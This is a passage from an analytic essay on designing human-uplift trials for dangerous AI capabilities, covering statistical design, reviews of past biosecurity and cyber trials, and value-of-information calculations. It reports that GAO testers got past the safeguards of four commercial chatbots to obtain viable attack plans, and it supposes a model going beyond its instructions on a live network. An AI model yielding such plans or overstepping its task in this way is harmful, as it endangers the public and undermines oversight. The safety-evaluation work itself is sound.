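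The interval covers the average effect across repeated trials, although the reanalysis describes it as the range that those trials might find. Under the same assumptions, the range for the true effect in a single new trial is wider, from −71% to +351%.

The change of units is another weakness. Van Zwet and colleagues measure effects in standard deviations, or on a comparable scale for yes-or-no outcomes, while METR's effect is the logarithm of a ratio of times. A τ of 0.2 can mean quite different things on those scales, and the reanalysis doesn't describe a conversion. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025), a statistical paper on the same problem, stresses that with so little data the assumption about τ needs an especially convincing basis. Medical trials and six economics meta-analyses are a weak basis for assuming a τ for trials of AI tools.

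The reanalysis is still right on its central point, and a simpler calculation supports it. The original interval for METR's first trial barely excludes zero. If the true effect varied between such trials by only about 4% of the time per task, the interval for the average effect would include zero. So the trial is good evidence that AI slowed down those developers on those tasks in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that it slowed down experienced developers in general.

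### Direct evidence on the size of the variation

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct estimate of τ for AI assistance in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*. They pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of programming productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The between-study variance was 0.22, so τ, its square root, is 0.47, which is larger than the average gain. The 95% prediction interval for the true effect in the next such study runs from about −0.6 to 1.3.

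The setting accounted for about 36% of this variation. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Evaluators could remove that part of the variation by running all their trials in the same kind of setting, though they would then learn less about other settings. The studies also differed in how they measured productivity. Most timed the tasks, but some counted lines of code or submitted changes.

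On a task that half of participants pass, van Zwet and colleagues' median τ of 0.16 corresponds to about 6 percentage points in the pass rate, the value in the example above, and Maier and colleagues' 0.47 corresponds to about 18 points. Results in persuasion research also vary a lot. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a demonstration of automated meta-analysis, attributes about 88% of the variation between results on AI-written persuasive messages to real differences between studies rather than chance.

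There is very little evidence for estimating τ for dangerous capabilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that access to language models made novices 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87), whereas Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of only 1.42 times from models of about the same generation. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but the first study scored answers and computer work, while the second scored physical experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, gives this mixture of methods as the reason not to compare such estimates directly. Two results from such different tasks can't provide a usable value of τ.

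So evaluators have to plan with a τ that could plausibly be 6 points or 18. With the invented costs, the best size is about 200 people per arm for a τ of 6 and about 70 for a τ of 18. A size of 120 per arm gives a variance within about 7% of the minimum in both cases, so they don't need to know which τ is right before they start. But τ has a large effect on what they can learn. In the invented example with a τ of 18, two studies at 50 and two at 90 would leave the decision score with a standard error of nearly 19 points.

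### Several models in one trial

Between-study variation affects comparisons within a trial much less. If a patient instructor raises everyone's success rate by 8 points, the gap between the weaker-model and stronger-model arms doesn't change. Evaluators who put both models in the same trial can therefore measure the slope of the link curve with little distortion from that trial's particular conditions.

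Costs also favor one large trial. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, and Righetti notes in his METR essay on the lessons of the Active Site trial that testing several models together is more efficient. Evaluators need a separate arm for each model to estimate the slope, but under the invented costs, adding an arm of 100 people costs $250,000, while running a separate trial with that one arm costs $1.75 million.

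The table compares four designs for studying models at scores of 50 and 90. It assumes that success rates near 50% vary between trials by 6 points, and that each trial's quirks shift both models' success rates equally. The trials have no control group.

| Design | People in total | Cost | Standard error of harm at 70 | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trials, one model in each | 400 | $7.0m | 3.9 | 0.20 |
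| One trial with both models | 400 | $2.5m | 6.5 | 0.13 |
| Two trials with both models in each | 400 | $4.0m | 4.9 | 0.13 |
| Four trials with both models in each | 800 | $8.0m | 3.5 | 0.09 |

A single trial with both models measures the slope better than four separate trials do, for about a third of the price. But it is much worse at measuring the level of harm, because anything peculiar to that trial shifts the whole line. If the participants were unusually able, both points would be too high and the fitted line would cross the harm threshold too early, an error that only more trials can correct.

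The design in the last row looks like the best value. Once evaluators have paid for four trials, adding the other model to each one costs another $1 million in total and cuts the standard error of the slope by more than half. An evaluator who can afford only two trials should also put both models in each. The cheap single trial estimates the slope precisely, but that is not evidence that the decision score is equally well known.

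### What trials with many models have found

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), the later of Merali's two trials of this kind on ordinary professional work, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to none. That left roughly 40 people per group, too few to learn much about any one model. But a line fitted across all the models showed that each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, and each tenfold increase in training computing power cut it by 6.3%. This is a link curve, with computing power in place of a proxy score.

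The design also showed that, as computing power rose, the quality of the models' unaided work improved steadily, but the quality of the work people did with them stayed flat. A trial with one model could not have shown this difference. If the same happened on a dangerous task, a proxy score could keep rising while the harm outcome hardly changed.

It's less clear that the slope would be the same in another trial. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Merali (2024) gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none, and found that a tenfold increase in computing power made them 12.3% faster, about twice the later estimate. The translators' grades also rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, whereas quality was flat in the later trial. Some of the difference may be chance, and translation is a different kind of work. But the difference suggests that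 a trial's quirks don't always shift every model equally. If so, the slope itself varies between studies, and the errors in the last column of the table are too small.

Even so, within-trial comparisons have a clear advantage. When Maier and colleagues added their programming studies one at a time by date, the average gain stayed about the same from 2022 to 2025, although the models had improved enormously. An average that includes all the earlier studies is slow to show a trend, and the tasks and settings differed between studies. But a flat average is what we would expect if differences between studies were large enough to hide differences between models.

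### Sharing a control group

If the harm threshold is an amount of uplift, each trial also needs people who work without a model. One control group can serve every model in the trial. The best size for it depends on the number of models, k. Suppose that each model arm has n people, the control group has m, and all the pass rates are similar. The variance of each comparison with the control group is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, and the total number of people is kn + m. Adding a person to the control group improves all k comparisons, while adding a person to one model arm improves only one. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when

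m = √k × n

With four models, the control group should therefore be twice the size of each model arm. In a trial of 600 people, that means 200 in the control group and 100 with each model, which gives each estimate of uplift a standard error of 6.1 points at pass rates near 50%. Five equal groups of 120 would give 6.5 points, so the square-root rule helps only a little. Most of the gain comes from sharing the control group, since four separate trials with 75 people in each arm would also use 600 people, but participant noise alone would give each estimate a standard error of 8.2 points.

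A shared control group also puts the same error into every uplift estimate. If the control group happens to do badly, all four models will seem to give more uplift than they do, and four alarming results will look like stronger evidence than they are. Under the square-root rule with four models, the control group contributes a third of the variance of each estimate. It doesn't affect the differences between models, so evaluators who only want the slope should leave it out. With 600 people in four arms of 150, the gap between two models would have a standard error of 5.8 points, compared with 7.1 if 200 of those people were in a control group.

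## Which models have served as anchors, and which others could?

The cheapest way to measure the slope of the link curve is to run one trial with a separate arm for each of several models. Merali did this with 13 models, but for ordinary professional work. Studies of dangerous capabilities have usually given participants either a single model or a free choice among several, and those models have nearly always been the strongest available.

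### The trials so far

RAND, an American think-tank, ran one of the first randomised exercises, using models from summer 2023. It asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with internet access alone and others with a language model as well. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64).

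Developers usually test one model at a time, which makes their trials the easiest to place on a link curve. Anthropic ran trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, participants with the model did 2.5 times as well at drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give the model a stricter safety designation, but it also cites samples of only 8 to 10 people in earlier uplift studies. With ten people split between two arms, each pass rate has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 5 in the invented example. McCaslin and colleagues think Anthropic's trial could be informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine the method.

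Amazon's trial was much larger. Its researchers worked with Nemesys Insights to recruit 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course. The participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with 35 to 49 people in each group for each type of weapon. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon called an uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones. Only the radiological plans met this test.

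The Amazon team also had experts rate the quality of the model's instruction, which is much cheaper than comparing groups. The experts rated 69% of the instruction on chemical weapons and 68% of the instruction on radiological weapons as expert level. Used as a proxy score, this rating would have put the two domains at almost the same point, although only one showed material uplift. A link curve fitted to radiological trials may therefore predict the results of chemical trials poorly.

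Outsiders can't put Amazon's result on a link curve because the company tested an unnamed model and then changed it before release. Amazon trained the model further on adversarial examples and updated its content filter, and it reports that the revised version no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon could supply the missing point by publishing benchmark scores for the version it originally tested.

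The paper on novice uplift cited above describes a trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers in which language models made novices 4.16 times as accurate. Participants attempted questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks, and the longest tasks took up to 13 hours. A critical essay on Substack, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the underlying accuracy as 5% without models and 17% with them. That is a ratio of 3.4, and rounding can't explain the whole difference from 4.16. The published figure may be an odds ratio, which would be about 3.9 at these rates, or an average adjusted for the mix of questions.

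This trial is closer to a benchmark than the others because its outcome is accuracy on benchmarks. It measures how much of a model's ability carries over to the person using it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with language models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, which is slightly above the experts but about half of what the latest models score alone. Those models are newer than the ones in the trial, so the comparison isn't exact. The trial doesn't show how much models help someone working at a laboratory bench.

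RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a cybersecurity trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had AI tools. RAND designed the trial to estimate uplift for people at different skill levels, which helps in deciding whom to worry about but is different from estimating uplift for models at different scores.

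The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested four commercial products without telling their developers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO staff ran one test on each product in spring 2026. All four products put up some resistance, but the testers got past it and obtained information for an attack in under 12 hours each time. Outside experts judged the plans viable. The GAO withheld which product produced which result. Even with the names, readers could not tell which product is most dangerous, because the single test of each one succeeded.

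| Study | Models | Participants | Main result | Could evaluators attach one proxy score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND attack-planning exercise | Unnamed models from summer 2023 | 15 teams | No significant difference in plan viability | No, models unnamed |
| Anthropic acquisition trial | Claude Opus 4 | Novices | 2.5 times the control group's performance | Yes |
| Los Alamos laboratory pilot | o1 | 10 novices | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 | Yes |
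| Active Site laboratory trial | Any current model from three companies | 153 novices | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% | No, several models in one arm |
| Scale AI benchmark trial | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | 57 novices | 4.16 times the control group's accuracy | No, several models in one arm |
| Amazon attack-planning trial | One unnamed pre-release model | 527 non-experts | Material uplift for radiological plans only | Only by Amazon |
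| GAO covert tests | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok | GAO staff | All four gave usable information | No, names withheld |
| Merali's later productivity trial, for comparison | 13 models, each with its own arm | More than 500 professionals | Each tenfold rise in training computing power cut task time by 6.3% | Yes |

The list is probably incomplete. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about 16 uplift studies in mid-2025. Nine were public, four were under review, and the researchers didn't expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Developers and governments may therefore have anchors that nobody else can use.

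Most anchors in the table were frontier models when they were studied, because developers test the models they are about to release and independent researchers want to know the worst that current models can do. The clearest exception is the Los Alamos pilot, which used a model that was about a year old when the results appeared. None of the trials of dangerous capabilities was designed to compare a weak model with a strong one in separate arms.

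### Why several models in one arm don't have a score

Participants in the Scale AI trial could use any of the models offered. The researchers allowed this because a real attacker could check one model's answer against another's, which people in a single-model trial can't do. But when participants use several models, evaluators have no obvious proxy score to attach to the result.

The score of the best available model can overstate the capability of the models that participants mostly used. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the Scale AI trial, and only 11% of participants used it. If the rest got most of their help from weaker models, their results describe those models better. An average of all the models' scores can understate that capability, because it gives a model that few people opened as much weight as the most popular one.

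Mistakes of this kind can shift the decision score a long way. In the invented example, suppose that evaluators run two studies of a model scoring 50, and two more in which participants can choose among models scoring up to 90. Participants in the second pair get as much help as a model scoring 75 would have given them. If the evaluators plot those results at 90, their line reaches the harm threshold at 82 instead of 70. A model scoring 80 would then pass, although its true harm outcome is 5 points above the threshold. The decision score would instead be too low if participants combined the models well enough to outperform anyone using the best one alone.

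The Scale AI platform tracked every use of a model, and Hong and colleagues recorded how much text each model handled in the Active Site trial, which also let participants switch models freely. Evaluators could narrow the uncertainty by using these records to weight each model's score by how much participants used it. But a short answer at a crucial step may matter more than hours of routine conversation. Participants also chose the models themselves, perhaps switching when they were stuck, so their choices could partly reflect how well they were doing.

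When the Scale AI team tested models alone on its long virology task, it counted refusals as zero, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. Counting refusals as failures could make a model's score much lower than the ability that a persistent participant could draw on. If so, an evaluator who plotted the result at that score would place the harm too low on the scale.

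Evaluators can still draw a rough conclusion if they assume that harm never falls as the score rises. If participants could choose among models scoring 60 to 80, a reassuring result supports clearing models up to 60, because every available model scored at least that high. An alarming result counts against models that score 80 or more, unless the danger came from combining several models. Neither result settles whether models between 60 and 80 are safe.

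Letting participants choose their model is the right design for a different question, which is how much all the models on the market help people today. A trial can answer both questions if it has one arm for each model and another in which people choose. At the costs assumed earlier, an extra arm of 100 people would add $250,000. It would also show how much people gain from having a choice, which the trials in the table can't show.

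### When newer also means stronger

If evaluators keep testing only the strongest models, each new trial will have a higher-scoring model than the last, but it will also take place in a later year, when people are better at using AI and other tools have improved. Evaluators won't be able to separate these effects by fitting a line to the results.

Suppose frontier models gain 10 points of proxy score each year, which raises the harm outcome by 5 points. Participants also get better at using models, which adds 2 points a year. A line through the annual results then has a slope of 0.7 per score point instead of the true 0.5. If a new model scoring 60 is released three years after the frontier passed that score, the old trial will understate the new model's harm outcome by 6 points. The true decision score would also fall by 4 points a year, even if no model changed.

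In uplift trials, the control group also changes over time. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that AI is now part of many ordinary tools, which makes it harder to define what people can do without it. The Scale AI team had to tell its control group to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid AI summaries. If the control group's success rate rises from 10% to 15% while the assisted group's stays at 30%, the uplift ratio falls from 3 to 2 even though the model hasn't changed.

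The baseline can affect how much uplift a trial finds. On the long virology task in the Scale AI trial, the researchers gave all participants the published paper describing the method they needed, and they think this probably reduced the apparent benefit of the models. Scale AI names this task as an exception to the general advantage for people with language models. If the open internet becomes as helpful as that paper, later trials could also find less uplift.

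Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by fitting the link curve to the assisted group's success rate instead of its uplift. They would still need to separate gains in people's skill from gains in the model's, most simply by including at least one older model in each new trial. If they study models scoring 50 and 90 in each of two years, the slope has a standard error of 0.125, the same as when date didn't matter, and the change between years doesn't bias it. The estimate of that change has a standard error of 5 points, so a drift of 2 points a year would be detectable only after about five years, or later if the trials differed in other ways.

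Merali avoided the problem by testing models of different ages in a single trial. The professionals all worked at about the same time, so the year of the trial couldn't explain why they worked faster with newer models.

### Which models could fill the gaps?

Older models are the obvious anchors for lower scores, as long as they remain available. Developers regularly withdraw old versions, and researchers outside the company may then be unable to repeat a trial. One remedy proposed by the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed is "versioned snapshots", frozen copies of a model that don't change during a study. Developers could also keep these copies for later studies.

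A snapshot also lets evaluators give an old anchor a new proxy score, which is useful because developers keep changing their tests. McCaslin and colleagues describe how OpenAI made a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols open-ended so that they would be harder and more realistic. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picked out three tests that he hadn't seen before. One gives the model the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and asks it to estimate the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The test draws on 21 unpublished experimental results. If tests like these become the standard, evaluators can place the 2025 trials on the new scale only by running the 2025 models on the new tests.

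Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so researchers can keep the same file for as long as they like, and no company can change it halfway through a trial. They can also get answers without asking a developer to switch off its safeguards. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher put one question about a laboratory technique to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, but the open-weight models all answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight model's answer at 85% and Claude Opus 5's at 75%.

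One question and one judge are much too little to rank these models, but the test illustrates why a proxy score applies to a model at a particular effort setting. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got 85% at its maximum setting and 75% at a lower one. Evaluators therefore need to use the same setting in the trial as in the proxy test. They could also lower the setting to create a weaker version of a strong model, and give each version its own arm in a trial. Both versions would be equally recent and come from the same developer.

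If a study finds that an open-weight model is dangerous, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers could also learn from the published result which model to use. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The best time for the trial would be before the developer releases the weights, while the result can still affect that decision.

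Smaller models from the same company can also serve as lower-scoring anchors without being older. For example, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini were both available in the Scale AI trial, and giving each its own arm would have allowed a comparison of two models from the same few months. However, developers often train small models to imitate the answers of larger ones, so small models may do well on short questions but cope badly with a confused beginner over several weeks. If so, a study of a small model would underestimate the harm outcome for a larger model with the same score.

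Developers could also use partly trained models. They save copies during training, and a series of these copies would cover a range of abilities with the same data and design. But an early copy hasn't learned to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so novices would get little help from it even if it contained useful information. The developer would have to teach every copy these skills with the same further training before a trial. Outside researchers would need developers' cooperation to get the copies. The copies may still be worth the effort for a developer that wants to know what a score of 70 implies before it trains a model that scores that high.

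Researchers should choose a weaker model and the task together. Because of the floor effect in the Active Site trial, a weaker model could hardly have done worse on the core sequence. Cell culture would have been a better task for detecting a difference between models, because more than half of each arm succeeded at it.

### Tests on real targets

The most realistic test of a biological or chemical attack would be too dangerous to run. The Amazon researchers instead had experts judge written plans, and they consider this limit unavoidable. Cybersecurity tests can be more realistic because the owner of a real computer network can agree to let an AI system attack it, as companies already do with human testers.

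Even with the owner's consent, safety limits which models evaluators can use. A system under attack may connect to other people's systems, and a model that goes beyond its instructions could damage organisations that never agreed to the test. Stronger models could do more damage before someone stops them, so evaluators will find it easiest to get permission for weaker ones, although they have most to learn from models near or above the decision score. If they test only weaker models, they have to extend the line beyond their data, which increases both the random error and the error from any undetected bend.

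Evaluators can test the stronger models on a simulated network. They could test the weaker models on both live and simulated networks, then use the difference to correct the simulated results for the stronger ones. In the invented example, if they run two live studies and two matching simulated ones, the estimated difference between live and simulated results has a standard error of 5 points. If separate simulated studies at 50 and 90 predict harm at 70 with a standard error of 2.5, the corrected prediction has a standard error of about 5.6.

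This correction assumes that the difference is the same for strong and weak models, which is doubtful. Defenders on a real network notice intrusions and respond, and a stronger model might be much better at dealing with those defenders. The weaker models' results would not show this. Having a person approve each action would allow tests of stronger models on live systems, but it would slow the tests and could prevent some of the behaviour they are meant to measure.

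### Replaying an old trial with new models

Reviewing the records of a finished trial may be a cheaper way to learn more from it. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial to find out why the models hadn't helped more. They focused on the part of the cloning task in which participants chose from 17 pieces of DNA and picked a method for joining them. This step takes place entirely on a computer, so language models should have been particularly good at it.

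In the language-model arm, up to 41% of the people who could have succeeded in the hands-on step made the right product (12 of 29). The original analysis put this rate at 21% (12 of 56), which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. Of the 77 people in the arm, 60 asked for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed that only 33 people used the right combination in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded.

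Rodriguez and colleagues then compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. They report that the older models made several serious mistakes that the newer ones do not make, and coped much worse with badly written prompts. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

A rough calculation suggests that better advice from a 2026 model might have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 22. This assumes that the model would have led 54 of the 60 people to the right pieces and method, and that 41% of them would then have succeeded at the hands-on step, as 12 of the original 29 did. But the 25 extra people might have been less skilled than the original 29. If they had succeeded at half that rate, the total would be about 17. The 41% also has a standard error of about 9 percentage points because it comes from only 29 people. These figures cover only one task, while the core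 sequence also required cell culture and virus production.

A replay is more reliable for the first question in a conversation than for later ones. If the new model answers differently, the participant might have asked a different next question, which the old transcript can't show. A replay also can't show whether people would have trusted the better answer, or whether the 17 who never asked for materials would have asked for them. For steps that depend on manual skill, such as keeping cells alive, a better written answer may make little difference.

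A replay can't replace an anchor study because it doesn't measure a new harm outcome. It is best used to forecast how a model would change one step of a task whose other steps researchers have already observed. It works for weaker models as well as stronger ones, needs only computer time and expert grading, and holds the participants' questions and the date of the trial fixed. Evaluators could therefore give the same prompts to models across the whole range of scores and look for the point at which the advice becomes reliable.

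Evaluators should check the method before relying on it. They could first replay the prompts with the mid-2025 models and see whether the forecast matches the actual count of 29 people who were ready for the hands-on step. A harder test would be to publish a forecast for a 2026 model, then run a new trial with one arm for that model and another for a mid-2025 model. If the gap between the arms were close to the forecast, evaluators would have some reason to trust replays for the models in between.

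## When is another study worth its cost?

Replaying old transcripts costs little, so evaluators can do it whenever the answer might be useful. A trial that costs $1.9 million and occupies a scarce team for more than a year needs a stronger justification. Greater precision alone isn't enough, because a more precise estimate doesn't help a regulator who would demand safeguards whatever the trial found.

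*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) shows how to calculate what an experiment is worth before running it. The method compares the expected outcome of the best decision available now with that of the best decision available after the experiment, averaged over the results it might produce. The difference is the *value of information*, the amount by which the experiment is expected to reduce losses from wrong decisions. This value is zero if every possible result would lead to the same decision.

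### What perfect information would be worth

Suppose a developer must decide whether to add extra safeguards to a model before releasing it. Releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 100 units. Adding them to a model that didn't need them causes a loss of 5, mostly from refused requests and lost customers. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, meaning over the harm threshold. The expected loss is then 100p without safeguards and 5(1 − p) with them. These are equal when p is 5/105, or about 4.8%, so the developer should add safeguards only if p is higher than that.

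A perfect study would remove whatever expected cost remains after the better of the two choices:

value of perfect information = min(100p, 5(1 − p))

When the probability p that the model is dangerous is 0.1%, a study is worth at most 0.1, because the developer would release the model anyway and would almost certainly be right. This maximum value peaks at 4.8 when p is 4.8%. It falls to 2.5 at p = 50%, even though evaluators are then most unsure whether the model is dangerous. The developer would already be adding safeguards, so a study could at best show, half the time, that they weren't needed.

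Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that an experiment is never worth more than the expected loss from deciding immediately. In the example, this limit stays below 5 units however much a miss costs. If a miss cost 100,000 units, the developer would put safeguards on nearly every model, so a study could save only the cost of those safeguards. Studies are therefore worth most when safeguards are expensive. A developer with a cheap and effective safeguard should usually apply it and skip the study.

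### What a real study is worth

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose that a study detects 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones, and that p is 5%. Without the study, the developer adds safeguards at an expected cost of 4.75. With it, the developer adds them only after an alarm, so missed dangers cost 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.0 and false alarms cost 0.95 × 0.1 × 5, or about 0.5. The total is about 1.5, so the study is worth about 3.3.

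If p is 50%, the same study is worth nothing because the developer would add safeguards whatever the result. A dangerous model passes 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, so a model that passes still has an 18% chance of being dangerous, far above the 4.8% threshold. With these error rates, the result can change the decision only if p is between about 0.6% and 18%.

People may commission studies that can't affect their decisions. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) cites earlier surveys, mostly about medical tests, in which respondents said they would pay for tests with little or no diagnostic value. They weren't spending real money, but a developer could be similarly drawn to a trial that looks responsible but can't change its plans.

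A study's size should also depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, with a 5% false-alarm rate. In the example, that study would be worth 4.3 at p = 5%. At p = 50% it would still be worth nothing, because a model that passed would have a 5.0% chance of being dangerous, just above the switching point. Their example of the smallest worrying effect is also a high one, a fivefold uplift, and a trial planned around it could easily miss a threefold uplift.

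There is no special reason to use the 5% significance level here. Raiffa and Schlaifer compared statisticians' reverence for figures like 5% and 95% to a superstition about unlucky numbers. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards should stay in place after an ambiguous result.

### Which model should evaluators study?

In the invented example, the best guess of the decision score is 70, with a standard deviation of 10. Each study has a standard error of 5 percentage points of harm, equivalent to 10 points of proxy score. The table applies the costs of 100 and 5 to models with different scores, assuming that evaluators know the slope of the link curve and that the decision concerns the model they study.

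| Proxy score | Chance the model is over the threshold | Value of perfect information | Value of one study | Value of four studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 53 | 4.8% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 16% | 4.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 70 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The best model to study scores about 53, which is 17 points below 70, the best guess of the decision score. A single study of it is worth 25 times as much as a study of a model that scores 70. The developer would drop the safeguards on a model at 70 only if the study's result were at least about 12 points of harm below the threshold. That is more than two standard errors, and the chance of such a result is about 5%. For a model at 53, a result 3.5 points below the threshold is enough, and the chance of that is about 75%.

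Under the assumption that harm never falls as scores rise, the best single study was also of a model scoring below 70, but at about 64. That calculation counted how much of the scale a safe result would clear and ignored the harm from clearing a dangerous model by mistake.

The table can also be used to judge how many studies are worth buying. If one unit is $1 million, a first trial of the model at 53 is worth $3.0 million, more than the Active Site trial cost. The expected loss after that trial would be about $1.7 million, so a second trial at the same price would cost more than it could save on this decision alone.

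### How much depends on the costs?

The best score to study depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to use unneeded safeguards, and people disagree about that. If a miss is twice as bad, the best score is about 66. If it is 200 times as bad, the best score is about 44. The best score equals the best guess of 70 only when the two errors are equally bad.

Using 100 for every miss also assumes that missing a model barely over the threshold is as bad as missing one far beyond it. If the harm instead grows in proportion to the excess, reaching 100 for a model 10 points past the decision score, the best score to study rises to about 57. The size of the shift is therefore uncertain, but its direction is the same for anyone who thinks misses are worse than false alarms.

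Evaluators may find it easier to agree on when to act than on how to value the harms. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the director of a clinic who is considering a new drug with unpleasant side effects. The director can decide how much higher the cure rate must be before the clinic adopts the drug, without putting a price on the side effects. A regulator could similarly ask how likely danger must be before a developer should add safeguards. An answer of 5% implies that missing a real danger is 19 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, and an answer of 20% implies that it is four times as bad.

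A developer and a regulator may give different answers, since the developer pays for the safeguards and the public bears most of the harm. If the developer's loss from a miss is 10 units instead of 100, it would release the model at 60 without safeguards, while the regulator would require them. The best model for the developer to study is one that scores 66, while the regulator's best choice scores 53. The two will therefore tend to choose different anchors when commissioning a trial, even if they agree about all the evidence so far.

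### Results that serve other models

The table counts only the decision about the model in the study, but a result also moves the link curve for every other model. If the slope is known and studies don't vary for other reasons, evaluators learn as much about the decision score from a study at one score as at any other. Suppose models scoring 50, 60 and 70 all await a decision. One study of the model at 70 is worth 0.1 for that model alone, but 2.6 for all three. A study at the decision score can therefore be worth its cost because it improves decisions about weaker models.

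If evaluators don't know the slope, they have to combine a study of the model at 70 with others to predict harm from a model at 53. They should then balance their studies around the score where decisions are likely to change. Two studies at 50 and two at 90 predict harm at 53 with a standard error of 3.3 points. Studies at 20, 40, 60 and 80 reduce that error to 2.5 points, though they predict harm at 70 less precisely than the first design.

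The switching score changes as evidence accumulates. If the best guess of the decision score stayed at 70 and its standard deviation fell from 10 to 5, the best model to study would be one scoring 62 instead of 53. Evaluators can therefore expect to study higher-scoring models over time, although this doesn't settle how each result should determine the next study.

### Showing that safeguards aren't needed

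At a score of 70 or above, the safeguards are already on, so a study can help only by showing that the developer could remove them. That matters because safeguards against biological misuse also block legitimate scientists, and Righetti expects such refusals to do more harm as models become more useful for research.

A small study is unlikely to deliver this benefit, because its evidence has to outweigh a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. Four studies of the model that scores 70 are worth more than six times as much as one, because they raise the chance of a convincing safe result from about 5% to 20%. At a score of 53, by contrast, the first study provides three-quarters of the value of four. So evaluators who want to test whether safeguards are unnecessary should either plan a large programme for one model or not run the test at all. A series of small trials of strong models would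 waste the most money, because each would be too weak to change anyone's mind.

### Delay

A study loses value while the developer waits for the result. If the costs in the example build up evenly over a model's 12 months in service, the study of the model at 53 is worth 3.0 with a result at release, but 1.5 with a result six months later. A result that arrives after the developer has replaced the model is worth nothing for that model, though it still improves the link curve.

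In an essay for METR (2026), Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, with developers relying on benchmarks for each release in between. If a trial showed that a released model needed stronger safeguards, the developer would tighten them, and a few months of higher risk might be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. For periods when regulators need constant evidence, Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out. That would shorten the delay, but it would be hard to separate differences between models from changes over time unless the organisers kept an older model in the trial throughout.

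He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse. It doesn't suit a model whose weights will be published, because nobody can recall them. The developer must then choose between publishing and not publishing, and both errors are more serious. Suppose wrongly publishing loses 400 units and needlessly withholding loses 50. Perfect information is then worth up to 44 units, compared with 4.8 before, and the best model to study scores about 58. A study that detects 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones would be worth 31 units at the switching point. Even if each month of waiting lost 2 units, the developer would do better to hold the model for six months and run the study first.

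A warning is also useless if the developer can't act on it. Righetti thinks the classifiers companies now use to catch dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. He recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, and deciding in advance which results would trigger their use. If a developer can't name a result that would change its plans, the trial is worth running only for what it would teach about other models.

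### When should a cheaper study come first?

A study can cost more than a benchmark but less than a laboratory trial. A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay proposes one in which experts work through a realistic scenario with a model's help and write a laboratory protocol. A control group does the same without the model, and a trusted practitioner then tests the protocols in a real laboratory. SecureBio considers very small laboratory experiments, such as recruiting ten friends for a weekend, little better than anecdotes.

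Suppose a full trial costs 1 unit, detects 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. An intermediate study costs 0.2 units and detects 90% of dangerous models, but clears only 60% of safe ones. The table gives expected costs when p is 5%, assuming the two studies' errors are independent.

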